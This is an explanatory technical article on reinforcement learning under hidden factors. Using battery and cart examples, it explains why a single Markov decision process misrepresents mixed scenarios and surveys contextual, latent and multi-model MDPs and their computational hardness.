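# Why reinforcement learning policies trained on mixed scenarios fail on new ones, and what a single Markov decision process leaves out

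## Policies, scenarios and Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, the situation changes, and the result receives a numerical score. Over many repetitions, the learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Researchers have trained such networks to play video games, steer high-altitude balloons and control the magnets of a fusion reactor, and engineers have tried them on batteries and power grids.

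Most of the trial and error happens in simulation, because learning takes more attempts than a physical system allows and an untrained controller can damage equipment. Someone therefore has to choose which conditions to simulate, and the real system will eventually encounter others. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, observes that the resulting controllers typically do not transfer even to settings that differ slightly from those in training. A household battery illustrates the terms needed to explain why.

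### An hourly battery operator

An operator might decide once an hour how a house with solar panels should use its battery. Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) automated this job in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids*, using Italian data and a simulated 21 kWh battery. The *state*, the information available to their controller each hour, consists of ten numbers: the battery's charge level and temperature, the previous hour's demand and solar output (as estimates of the current ones), the buying and selling prices of electricity, and four numbers that encode the time of day and of year.

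The *action* is one number between 0 and 1. If the panels produce 3 kW while the house draws 1 kW, an action of 0.75 stores 1.5 kW of the 2 kW surplus and sells the other 0.5 kW to the grid. When the house draws more than the panels produce, the action sets the share of the shortfall that the battery covers.

At the end of the hour, the system is in a new state. Part of the change can be calculated from the action, since a battery with a charging efficiency of 90 percent gains 1.35 kWh from an hour at 1.5 kW. The rest is chance, because nobody knows exactly how much power the house will draw or how cloudy it will be. *Diffusion-Based Forecasting for Uncertainty-Aware Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of battery trading in New York State, divides the problem the same way. Its charge level follows from the action, while prices move at random. *Transition probabilities* cover both parts.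 The expression p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

The *reward* is the controller's score for each hour. In Salaorni and colleagues' work, it is the net income from trading with the grid, minus the cost of battery wear and a small penalty if the controller selects a physically impossible action. They calculate the cost of wear as a share of the battery's €3,000 replacement cost. If the battery's life ends at 80 percent of its original capacity, an hour of use that removes 0.001 percentage points of capacity costs 15 cents.

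The goal is to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole run, because an operator who looked only at the next reward would sell the stored energy at three in the afternoon and have nothing left for the evening peak. Later rewards are often discounted, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Small differences in γ matter a great deal when the steps are short. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) trains a controller to even out the output of solar panels minute by minute, and sets γ to 0.999 so that mistakes made hours earlier still count. At that value, a reward three hours away keeps about 84 percent of its weight, compared with 16 percent at 0.99.

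A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. For example, Salaorni and colleagues use the policy "always send half to the battery" as one of their baselines. Their learned policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Both policies are *memoryless*, meaning their actions depend only on the current state.

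A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution over starting states. It assumes that, once the current state and action are known, information from earlier hours does not improve the forecast of the next state, and that the probabilities in that forecast are the same in every run. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. Salaorni and colleagues treat their ten numbers as sufficient. The New York study gives its controller only the charge level and the price, and models the task as one in which the controller cannot observe part of the state.

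### Learning from simulated episodes

The designer of such a controller seldom knows the transition probabilities, so the learning algorithm works from samples. It runs the simulation from a starting state to a final hour and records each state, action, reward and next state. One such run is called an *episode*. The network starts with random weights and makes poor choices. A policy-gradient method then uses the recorded episodes to estimate which small change in the weights would raise the expected return, makes that change, and runs new episodes with the updated network. Salaorni and colleagues use a popular variant called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict returns and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Q-learning instead estimates the return that follows each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate.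 For a small problem, a table can hold these estimates. *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) describes the deep version, in which a neural network replaces the table and learns from historical or simulated prices. This version needs no model of prices, but someone still has to specify how the battery behaves.

A policy can be trained and evaluated on a single set of conditions. Yin, She and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework*, give a teaching example in which the state is the hour, price, load and battery charge level, and the actions are charge, idle and discharge. They train for 300 episodes on one artificial day. On that day the learned policy costs $180.19, against $191.58 with no battery. As they point out, training and evaluation use the same profile, so the result confirms that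 the program works. It does not show how the policy would perform on a different day.

The usual response is to train on *mixed scenarios*, where a scenario is one complete setting of the conditions under which an episode runs. The simulator draws a random scenario for each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and a single network learns from all the episodes. In *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, a scenario is a calendar day of 1,440 solar measurements. Salaorni and colleagues draw one of 370 household demand profiles for each episode, reset the battery, and carry the policy over to the next household.

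Training on scenarios generated from random simulator settings is called *domain randomization*. Its early uses were in robotics, to make policies trained in imperfect simulators work on real machines. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The algorithm maximizes the expected return averaged over the distribution of simulators, rather than the expected return in one simulator.

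### Scenarios as contexts

Averaging over scenarios raises the question of what kind of mathematical object the collection is. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied the model that much later work has adopted. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device, when the site may know none of these. They define a *contextual MDP* as a tuple

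(C, S, A, M(c)),

where C is a set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions common to all of them, and M is a function that assigns an ordinary MDP to every context c:

M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ(s′ | s, a), rᶜ(s), ρᶜ).

The context may change the terms with superscripts, which are the transition probabilities, the rewards and the distribution ρ of starting states. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs that share their states and actions.

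The battery model in *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a charging efficiency and a discharging efficiency, each a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. Both help determine the next charge level, but neither is in the ten-number state above. A simulator that draws a new efficiency for each episode therefore produces a contextual MDP whose context the controller cannot read from the state. Such a context is called a *hidden factor*.

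Hallak and colleagues advise against appending c to the state because no action leads from a state in one context to a state in another, so the enlarged process splits into disconnected parts. Separate transition probabilities for each context are more compact. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does include the context in the underlying state, and requires it to stay fixed during an episode. The two formulations differ only in how they represent c. The important distinction for control is whether the policy receives c. A policy that does is a *context-aware policy*. If the policy does not receive c and the designer still treats all scenarios as one MDP over the observed state, the result is the *single-MDP model*. Its weakness is that a mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP.

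Assuming that the context stays fixed is an idealization. Biedenkapp gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Friction changes abruptly in the middle of the episode, then stays roughly constant again. Peng and colleagues held mass and damping fixed within an episode but varied the delay between actions at every step. A battery's usable capacity is nearly constant over a day but clearly not over several years. A fixed context is a reasonable model when the context changes slowly compared with the length of an episode.

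### What counts as a new scenario

A scenario can be new to a policy in several ways, some more demanding than others. In the least demanding case, the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the training scenarios. Procgen, a set of video games in which a random seed generates each level, is an example. In the standard test described by Kirk and colleagues, a policy is trained on 200 levels and then scored on levels from the full range of seeds.

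When a scenario has a measurable parameter, a new value can lie between the training values (*interpolation*) or outside their range (*extrapolation*). If a controller trains with charging efficiencies of 85 and 95 percent, a battery at 90 percent requires interpolation and one at 70 percent requires extrapolation. With two parameters, a test can also combine familiar values in a pair that never occurred in training. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.8 is then a new combination. They expect interpolation along a measurable scale to be the easiest case. They see no reason to expect correct behavior from standard methods under extrapolation, because nothing in training determines what the policy does at values outside the training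 range.

*Out of distribution* is a broader term than extrapolation. It covers scenarios that the training distribution did not produce, as well as those it produced much more or less often. A controller that was trained on two cold snaps and encounters forty in its first winter is out of distribution, even if each of the forty resembles one of the two.

Published tests often mix these cases. Salaorni and colleagues split 398 household profiles at random into 370 for training and 28 for testing, so the test households are fresh draws from the same pool. The test year, however, comes after the training years, and the random split does not control how its prices differ from earlier ones. In that test, the learned policy costs 6.7 percent less than the best fixed rule, which is to leave the battery alone. They also multiply all prices by factors from 0.1 to 2 and report that the approach adapts.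 But they apply each factor in both training and testing, so this experiment shows that the method can learn under other price levels, not that an already trained policy can cope with them.

### Partial observation and belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the policy receives only an observation of the state. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function that determines which observation each state produces. A contextual MDP with a hidden context is a special case in which the full state is the pair (s, c) and the observation is s alone.

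The current observation no longer determines what will happen next, so past observations and actions become useful. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the *belief* as the probability distribution over the hidden state given all observations and actions so far. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action. When only the context is hidden, Bayes' rule implies that after a move from s to s′ under action a, the new belief in context c is proportional to the old belief multiplied by pᶜ(s′ | s, a). If the reward also depends on the context, the product includes a similar factor for the reward.

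Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that the battery is sound or worn. After an hour of charging, the gauge has risen by an amount that has probability 0.6 if the battery is worn and 0.1 if it is sound. The operator's belief that it is worn rises from 0.5 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. Another hour with the same probabilities raises it to about 97 percent. This calculation is easy with two contexts, but in larger problems, exact beliefs and the policies that make the best use of them are far beyond practical computation, as Murphy notes, so designers use approximations.

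### Three causes of failure

A policy trained on mixed scenarios may do badly in a new one because of an unseen factor, too few training scenarios, or deployment outside the training range. An unseen factor can hurt performance even in the training scenarios, because the same observed state may require opposite actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. With too few training scenarios, a policy can do badly even when the state hides nothing and the new scenario comes from the same distribution, because a small sample does not determine how unfamiliar scenarios behave. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) models this situation as an "epistemic POMDP". Outside the training range, even a context-aware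 policy trained on unlimited scenarios from inside the range can do badly, because no training episode corrected its behavior there.

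## Why one Markov decision process cannot represent a hidden factor

More simulation can train a policy on more, and more varied, scenarios, but it does not provide information about which scenario the policy is in. When a factor missing from the observed state changes what the actions do, the model of the problem is already wrong before training begins. One of the simplest examples is a motor that may be wired backwards.

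### A motor that may be wired backwards

A cart sits at position s on a line, and a controller chooses a push a. The next position is

s′ = s + c·a,

where c is +1 if the wiring is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The simulator picks c with a fair coin flip at the start of each episode and then keeps it. The controller sees the position but not the wiring.

Suppose an engineer records many episodes of random pushes and fits one MDP to all of them. After a push of +1, the cart goes right in half of the records and left in the other half. The fitted transition probabilities, or *kernel*, are therefore one half for each direction, so in this model the average movement is zero and a push only adds noise.

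If the cart should be at position 0 and the cost is the squared distance from it, the expected cost after a push is

E[(s + c·a)²] = s² + a²,

because the cross term 2sa·E[c] vanishes. The best push is then zero, from every position and at every step, so the optimal controller for the fitted model leaves the cart wherever it started. On the real cart, a push of 0.01 reveals c, and the second push can put the cart exactly on the target.

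The frequencies of one half are correct, so more data would not help. The error is that the fitted model treats successive moves as independent coin flips. Under this model, ten pushes of +1 produce a random walk that typically ends about three units from its start and ends ten units away only once in 512 runs, whereas the real cart ends ten units away every time. Knowing a single earlier move changes the forecast from one half to a certainty, which violates the Markov property that an MDP assumes. Benad and colleagues prove a lemma about such actuator inversions, and their reversed trackpad has the same structure as the cart.

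Real machines show milder versions of the same thing. Murillo-González and Liu (2025), in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, describe a ground vehicle that cannot recognize the terrain under it. When it executes the same command from what looks like the same state, its position and heading change very differently from one terrain to the next. They argue that random noise alone cannot explain the differences, and they list shifting payloads, tire wear and failing actuators as other hidden causes.

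### Fitted probabilities that depend on the policy

Anyone who counts transitions in a process with a hidden context obtains an apparent kernel over the observed state:

p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c P(c | s, a) · pᶜ(s′ | s, a).

Each pᶜ is a property of the physical system and stays the same whatever the controller does. The weights P(c | s, a), however, depend on who gathered the records, because each weight is the share of records with state s and action a that came from context c.

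With random pushes, the cart's position carries no information about its wiring, so each weight is one half. Suppose instead that the cart starts at 0 and the policy always pushes +1. Only a correctly wired cart reaches position 1, so every recorded push of +1 from there moves the cart right. The fitted probability of moving right from position 1 is then 1, compared with one half under random pushes.

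The problem can be worse if the records come from an operator who knows the wiring and wants to go right. The operator pushes +1 on normal carts and −1 on reversed ones, so every cart moves right. In the fitted kernel, both pushes therefore move the cart right with certainty. Training on that model gives a controller no basis for choosing between the pushes, and whichever one it picks, it drives half of the carts the wrong way. Logs from experienced human operators carry this risk because the operators often know things that are missing from the recorded state.

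A single-MDP model assumes fixed transition probabilities, but the values that fit best change whenever the policy does. Reinforcement learning changes the policy after every batch of episodes, so the best-fitting transition kernel can drift during training even though the simulator stays the same.

Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, show how to compute the weights when the designer has a finite list of candidate models and a probability λₘ for each. Let bₜ,ₘ(s) be the joint probability that model m is the true one and that the system is in state s at step t. At the first step, this is λₘ times the probability of starting in s. After that,

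bₜ₊₁,ₘ(s′) = Σ_{s,a} pᵐ(s′ | s, a) · πₜ(a | s) · bₜ,ₘ(s).

If a policy uses only the state and the time step, the weight of model m in the apparent kernel at step t is bₜ,ₘ(s) divided by its sum over all models. The policy π appears inside the sum, so changing the policy changes the weights.

The simplest shortcut averages the models' transition kernels, weighted by the initial probabilities λₘ, and solves the resulting MDP, known as the mean value problem. An older and better method, Weight-Select-Update, keeps a separate value function for each model but still combines them with the initial λₘ. Su and Petrik object that merely being in a state is evidence about which model is true. Their algorithm recomputes the weights as the policy changes, and they prove that it never does worse than Weight-Select-Update, though it is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum.

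### Ten steps in scenario A or B

A small example shows how much reward a controller loses by using the wrong model. Each episode takes place in scenario A or scenario B and lasts ten steps. Every step starts from the same observed state, so the controller cannot tell the scenario from the state. Action 1 gives a reward of +1 in A and −1 in B, action 2 gives the reverse, and a safe action gives 0.2 in both. The controller sees each reward.

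Suppose the two scenarios are equally likely. For a memoryless policy, actions 1 and 2 both earn an average of zero, and so does any random mixture of them. Its best option is to play safe ten times and earn 2.

A policy with memory can take action 1 on the first step. If the reward is +1, the scenario is A, and the policy repeats action 1 for a total of 10. If the reward is −1, the policy switches to action 2 and finishes with −1 + 9 = 8. The average is 9. A context-aware policy, which knows the scenario from the start, receives 10.

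The policy loses the missing point because it has to find out which context it is in. Hallak and colleagues observe that some loss of this kind is guaranteed in every new episode until the policy has identified the context. The total shortfall against a policy that already knows the context therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and in this example it is about 100 points after 100 episodes.

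In the single-MDP model, each reward from action 1 or 2 is an independent coin flip, so a success on the first step carries no information about the second. The model predicts a return of 0 for the try-once policy and 2 for the safe policy. A designer who relied on it would choose the safe policy and get seven fewer points per episode.

Now suppose A has probability 0.9 in training. Action 1 averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step, so the best memoryless policy always takes it and earns an average of 8. Action 1 beats the safe action whenever the probability of A exceeds 0.6. The policy with memory also starts with action 1. It earns 10 in A and 8 in B, for an average of 9.8, so memory adds only 1.8 points on the training scenarios.

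Then suppose that the odds are reversed in deployment and nobody retrains either policy. The memoryless policy earns 10 in one episode out of ten and −10 in the other nine, an average of −8. The policy with memory averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

| Policy | A and B equally likely | A has probability 0.9 | Trained with A at 0.9, deployed with A at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 2 | 8 | −8 |
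| Tries once and remembers | 9 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Knows the scenario | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both scenarios had appeared in training, and only their frequencies changed in deployment. The memoryless policy's score still fell by 16 points, because the policy reflected the frequency of A as if it were a property of action 1. The memoryless policy trained at equal odds scored 2 points in training, compared with 8 for the first policy, but after the reversal it would still earn 2, ten points more than the first policy would.

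Memory helps here because the episode continues after the test. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) gives a version with only one move, in which two actions lead to the target in opposite environments. Any fixed choice fails in one of them, so the best guarantee is to choose at random and succeed half of the time. If the ten-step example is generalized to T steps, at equal odds, the expected return is T − 1 for a policy that tests and 0.2T for one that plays safe, so testing is better whenever the episode has at least two steps.

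The payments in A and B are also unusually informative. Raskin describes a card game in which the player must guess which of two card types is duplicated in the deck. Each draw shows the duplicated type with probability 2/3, so the chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially with the number of draws but never reaches zero. If the payments in A and B were that noisy, the policy with memory would need several tries, and its return at equal odds would be lower than 9.

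### What puts the Markov property back

The problem is the choice of state, not MDPs themselves. Adding the wiring, c, to the cart's state makes the process an ordinary MDP again, because position, wiring and push together determine the next position. If a sensor reports the wiring, the controller needs nothing more.

If no sensor measures c, the process with c added to its state is a POMDP. Raskin shows that every strategy's value in this POMDP equals its average value across the original collection of environments. The POMDP can be turned into an MDP whose states are beliefs, with the same optimal value. The complete history would also work as a state, although it grows with every step.

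A much smaller summary is often enough. In the ten-step example, the controller is always in one of three conditions: it has not tested yet, it knows that the scenario is A, or it knows that the scenario is B. With k steps left, knowing the scenario is worth k. At equal odds, not having tested is worth

Vₖ = max(0.2 + Vₖ₋₁, k − 1), with V₀ = 0.

This gives V₁ = 0.2, V₂ = 1 and V₁₀ = 9. Ordinary dynamic programming on these three states finds the policy that a one-state MDP cannot express. Raskin describes the general form for cases where evidence rules environments out completely. Each state pairs the observed state with the set of environments that remain possible, so there are at most |S| · 2ⁿ states for n environments.

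The argument against a single MDP also depends on the hidden factor staying the same from step to step. If the cart's wiring were chosen at random again before every push, the fitted kernel would be exactly right, and so would the random walk it predicts. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) calls kernels that are drawn again at every step *resampled* and kernels that stay fixed *static*. For a battery, the transition probabilities can account for load noise that is independent from hour to hour, but not for charging efficiency, which stays the same from one hour to the next.

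A wrong model does not always produce a bad policy. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) tested two standard control problems. In the first, a cart must keep a pole upright while the pole's mass and length vary between instances. They compared a model that pools the data from all instances with one that infers the current instance's hidden parameters. The model that infers the parameters had about a third of the pooled model's squared error in predicting changes in the cart's velocity, and about a sixth in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity. These better predictions did not change the right decision, because the cart should move left if the pole falls left, whatever the pole weighs.

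The second problem is a double pendulum that has to swing itself upright. A policy learned for one pair of masses generally does badly with another. On a new pendulum, a learner using inferred parameters came close to the best possible performance within 5 episodes, while one that started from the averaged model needed 15. The slower learner succeeded because it kept learning from the new pendulum, which a policy with frozen weights would not have done.

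A persistent hidden factor that changes the dynamics therefore makes the single-MDP model wrong, but how much return the policy loses depends on whether the factor also changes the best action. The usual argument does not distinguish between the model being wrong and the policy losing return.

### Models that keep the factor separate

Several research communities have defined models that explicitly represent the hidden factor, with overlapping names. The models differ mainly in what is hidden and for how long.

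In the *hidden-parameter MDP* of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, the transition probabilities depend on a vector of parameters θ, while the reward is the same in every instance. θ is drawn at the start of each instance and stays fixed until the next, and the agent knows when a new instance begins. Similarly, someone who picks up an unfamiliar baseball bat doesn't know its weight, but the weight won't change during the swing.

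Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, let hidden parameters affect the reward as well as the dynamics. For example, a robot arm may have to deliver an unknown payload, which affects the dynamics, to an unknown destination, which affects the reward. Each cause can have its own hidden variable. If three causes can each take ten values, there are 1,000 combinations but only 30 individual values to learn. Their agent infers the variables at test time, whereas other designs train an encoder to do this.

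The original definition keeps the parameter fixed within an episode, but later users have relaxed this. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adds transition probabilities for the parameter, so that it can change during an episode. Murillo-González and Liu use the generalized model for their ground vehicle, which detects changes in the situation while driving.

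*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a *latent MDP* as a finite set of M MDPs, one of which is drawn at random at the start of each episode and kept hidden from the agent. The paper's policies map the whole history, including past rewards, to an action. The example with scenarios A and B is a latent MDP with M = 2.

The *multi-model MDP* is nearly the same object but has a different purpose. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton developed it in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* for decisions about blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. They wanted a treatment policy that takes all the models into account and is no more complicated than a policy based on one of them. Researchers who use multi-model MDPs therefore usually look for the best policy that depends only on the current state and time step, even though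 a policy that also uses the history may do better. Su and Petrik defend this restriction by arguing that such policies are easier to compute, analyze and deploy.

In a *contextual MDP with a drifting context*, the hidden factor changes over time according to its own dynamics. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models these dynamics as cₜ ~ p(cₜ | cₜ₋₁), with changing wind as an example. It proves that four consecutive observations are enough to recover the distribution over the context at a given moment, up to a relabeling of its values. Among other conditions, different contexts must produce distinguishable dynamics. One of the four observations comes after that moment, so the estimate lags the context by one step.

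When the context is fixed, a controller that has become certain of it stays certain and can stop testing. Raskin reports that the controller's expected uncertainty never increases in this case. If the context drifts, that certainty does not last, and a policy that tested once and relied on the remembered result would eventually act on outdated information.

| Model | What is hidden | Within an episode | What an optimal policy needs |
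|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-parameter MDP | Parameters of the dynamics | Fixed in the original definition | State and belief about the parameters |
| Generalized hidden-parameter MDP | Parameters of the dynamics and reward | Fixed in the original definition, variable in later uses | The same, with rewards as further evidence |
| Latent MDP | Which of M MDPs is active | Fixed | State and belief over the M MDPs |
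| Multi-model MDP | Which of M models is true | Fixed | The same, though most work allows only state and time |
| Contextual MDP with a drifting context | The current context | Changes at random | State and a belief that also allows for drift |

All of these models can assign probabilities to the hidden values, but sometimes nobody has those probabilities. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) consider experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird population, with no reason to trust any expert over the others. They look for the policy with the best worst-case reward, and treat the choice of expert as a hidden part of the state that an adversary sets at the start.

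### What the correct model costs to solve

Restoring the Markov property makes the problem well defined, but it is still hard to solve. Steimle and colleagues prove that solving a multi-model MDP is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. An ordinary MDP with known probabilities can be solved in polynomial time.

Restricting the search to memoryless policies does not remove the computational difficulty. Kwon and colleagues note that finding the best memoryless policy for a latent MDP is NP-hard, and that finding the best history-based policy is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, contains NP. According to Raskin, two environments are enough for NP-hardness, even when only an approximate value is required.

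The worst-case objective is no easier. It is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon when policies can use the full history. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that when policies use only the current state and the time step, the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. This places it between NP and PSPACE.

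These results assume that the designer knows every candidate model. Learning the models from experience adds a separate difficulty. For latent MDPs with S states, A actions and M contexts, Kwon and colleagues prove that in some instances any algorithm needs on the order of (SA)ᴹ episodes to find even an approximately optimal policy. With 10 states and 3 actions, (SA)ᴹ is 900 for two contexts and about 24 million for five. The bound holds even if each MDP is deterministic. If the contexts differ enough in their dynamics, a polynomial number of episodes can be enough.

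Two results show that the problem is less severe under certain conditions. With M contexts and all rewards between 0 and 1, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of what the best history-based policy earns, because one context accounts for at least 1/M of the achievable total and a memoryless policy can specialize in it. In scenarios A and B the ratio is 2/9, below the bound of 1/2, because rewards can be negative. The problem is also easier when the hidden factor stays fixed. For this case, Raskin describes a method that approximates the best achievable value to any chosen precision by rounding beliefs and dropping environments that have become very unlikely. For the long-run objectives he studies, no such method can exist for POMDPs in general.

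History-based policies may also lose their theoretical advantage when they have to be computed. In Su and Petrik's experiments, existing algorithms for history-based policies solved the full problem so poorly that their policies were worse than those from Su and Petrik's own algorithm, which found a good solution to the restricted problem without using history.

The hardness has a common cause, which is that dynamic programming, the method behind most MDP algorithms, fails. Dynamic programming relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Benyamine and colleagues use a small example to show how a static hidden factor breaks this equation. A machine earns 1 in each step, then either keeps running with probability X or stops forever. X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each machine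 and never changes. With a discount factor of one half, the average value of a running machine is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. If the Bellman equation held with the average X of one half, 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 would also equal 1.386, but it equals only 1.347.

The gap arises because each step a machine survives is evidence about its hidden factor. A new machine survives its first step with probability 1/2. A machine that has survived one step survives the next with probability 2/3, and one that has survived two steps survives the next with probability 3/4. The example involves no decisions, so the hidden factor alone causes the gap.

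A designer could combine the returns from different possible kernels by taking the average, the worst case, the best case or a percentile. Benyamine and colleagues call such rules risk measures and determine which are compatible with dynamic programming. They consider rules that depend only on the distribution of returns and never rate a higher return as worse. If the kernel stays fixed, only the worst case and the best case are compatible. If it is redrawn at every step, the average is compatible as well. Percentiles are incompatible in both settings. Domain randomization maximizes the average return over simulators that usually stay fixed for an episode, a combination that the theorem excludes.

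A single Markov decision process can represent even the worst case only if the possible transition kernels form a convex set and vary independently from one state to another. A single hidden factor violates the second condition because, as Hallak and colleagues point out, fixing one transition fixes all the others. A solver that assumes independence would guard against impossible cases, such as a motor that is reversed at position 3 and normal at position 4. Su and Petrik note that policies computed this way tend to be overly conservative. The two conditions also explain why worst-case planning can be tractable in Benyamine and colleagues' framework but PSPACE-complete for a finite list of environments.

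The theorem concerns value functions that assign one number to each observed state. Q-learning depends on such a function and on the Bellman equation, so its usual guarantees do not hold for a mixture of scenarios. A policy-gradient method that scores complete episodes can still increase the true average return, but the best policy it can reach may be poor if the network receives only the current state. The alternative is a value function over an enlarged state, which for a hidden factor includes the history or the belief.

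## How training on a mixture of scenarios produces a compromise policy

With n training scenarios, the average return that domain randomization maximizes is

J(π) = (1/n) · Σ_c J_c(π),

where J_c(π) is the expected return of policy π in scenario c. A context-aware policy can make every term in the sum as large as possible, but for a memoryless policy all n terms depend on the same action probabilities. If two scenarios call for different actions in the same state, a gain in one usually costs something in the other, and training favors whichever trade gives the highest average. Biedenkapp observes that policies trained this way are therefore often suboptimal in individual environments. The loss can be trivial or it can be most of the achievable return.

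### When one policy can serve every scenario

Suppose the cart from the previous section, with s′ = s + c·a, has a motor whose strength c is either 1 or 3 with equal probability. A controller that is given c can put the cart on target with one push, −s for the weak motor and −s/3 for the strong one. Without c, the push that minimizes the average squared distance after one step is −0.4s. This push leaves the cart with 60 percent of its original distance to go if the motor is weak, and overshoots by 20 percent if it is strong. After five such pushes, the remaining distance is 8 percent with the weak motor and 0.03 percent with the strong one, so the compromise still brings the cart close to the target but takes a little longer.

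With a motor of strength c, a push of −g·s multiplies the distance by |1 − c·g|, which is less than 1 only if c·g is between 0 and 2. A small enough positive g therefore shrinks the distance for any collection of positive strengths, but no g does so for both a normal motor and a reversed one, because their strengths have opposite signs.

Benad and colleagues turn this distinction into a definition. They rescale returns between fixed low and high bounds for each task, so that the rescaled return J̄_c(π) normally lies between 0 and 1. Let π*_c be the best policy for context c. The contexts are *non-overlapping* if there is a number ε > 0 such that every memoryless policy π satisfies

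max_c [J̄_c(π*_c) − J̄_c(π)] ≥ ε.

This means every memoryless policy falls short of the best possible return by at least ε in at least one context. Otherwise, the contexts are *overlapping*.

Taken literally, the definition makes almost all contexts non-overlapping. Even the carts with strengths 1 and 3 are non-overlapping if speed counts, because no single push is exactly right for both. A useful definition would ignore shortfalls below some tolerance, such as 0.05. Benad and colleagues describe their definition as conceptual. They assign the labels in their experiments by judgment, based on how well strong memoryless baselines perform and whether the contexts make actions incompatible.

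The definition also concerns the worst context, whereas training maximizes the average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and some policy stays within 0.05 of the best return in each of 20 scenarios. The policy with the highest average then has a total shortfall of at most 20 × 0.05 = 1, but that shortfall could all come from one scenario in which the policy fails completely. Maximizing the worst-case return instead prevents this, though Biedenkapp notes that it produces very conservative policies with lower average returns.

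### What the actuator-inversion lemma proves

When a hidden switch reverses the controls, Benad and colleagues can bound what any memoryless policy achieves. Let J₊(π) be the return with normal wiring and J₋(π) the return with reversed wiring. The negated policy −π makes each push with the probability that π gives to the opposite push. Running π on a reversed machine has the same effect as running −π on a normal one, so if the reward treats both directions alike,

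J₋(π) = J₊(−π).

With both wirings equally likely, the average return is therefore

½[J₊(π) + J₋(π)] = ½[J₊(π) + J₊(−π)].

The average can be high only if a policy and its opposite both do well on a normal machine. This is usually impossible in tasks such as reaching a goal, because actions that move the machine toward the goal move it away when reversed. The lemma therefore assumes that J₊(π) + J₊(−π) ≤ 2Δ for every memoryless policy π, which implies that no memoryless policy averages more than Δ.

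Benad and colleagues conclude that memoryless training must fail when Δ is small compared with the best return for each wiring. But Δ cannot be that small if returns are never negative. A policy that is perfect with normal wiring and earns nothing with reversed wiring averages half of the best return, so Δ is at least half. A policy that never pushes also sets a lower bound on Δ, because reversing the wiring doesn't change what it does. The lemma can prove a loss of more than half only in tasks where the wrong action earns a negative return.

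The assumption about Δ can also fail outright, because the observed state sometimes reveals the wiring. Suppose the cart always starts at position 1 and the target is 0. A memoryless policy can push −1 from position 1, which moves a normal cart to the target and a reversed one to position 2. A normal cart never visits position 2 under this policy, so the policy can push +2 there, which takes the reversed cart to 2 − 2 = 0. The policy gets both carts to the target within two pushes by using the cart's position in place of memory. If carts could also start at position 2, that position would no longer identify the wiring and this method would stop working.

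### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

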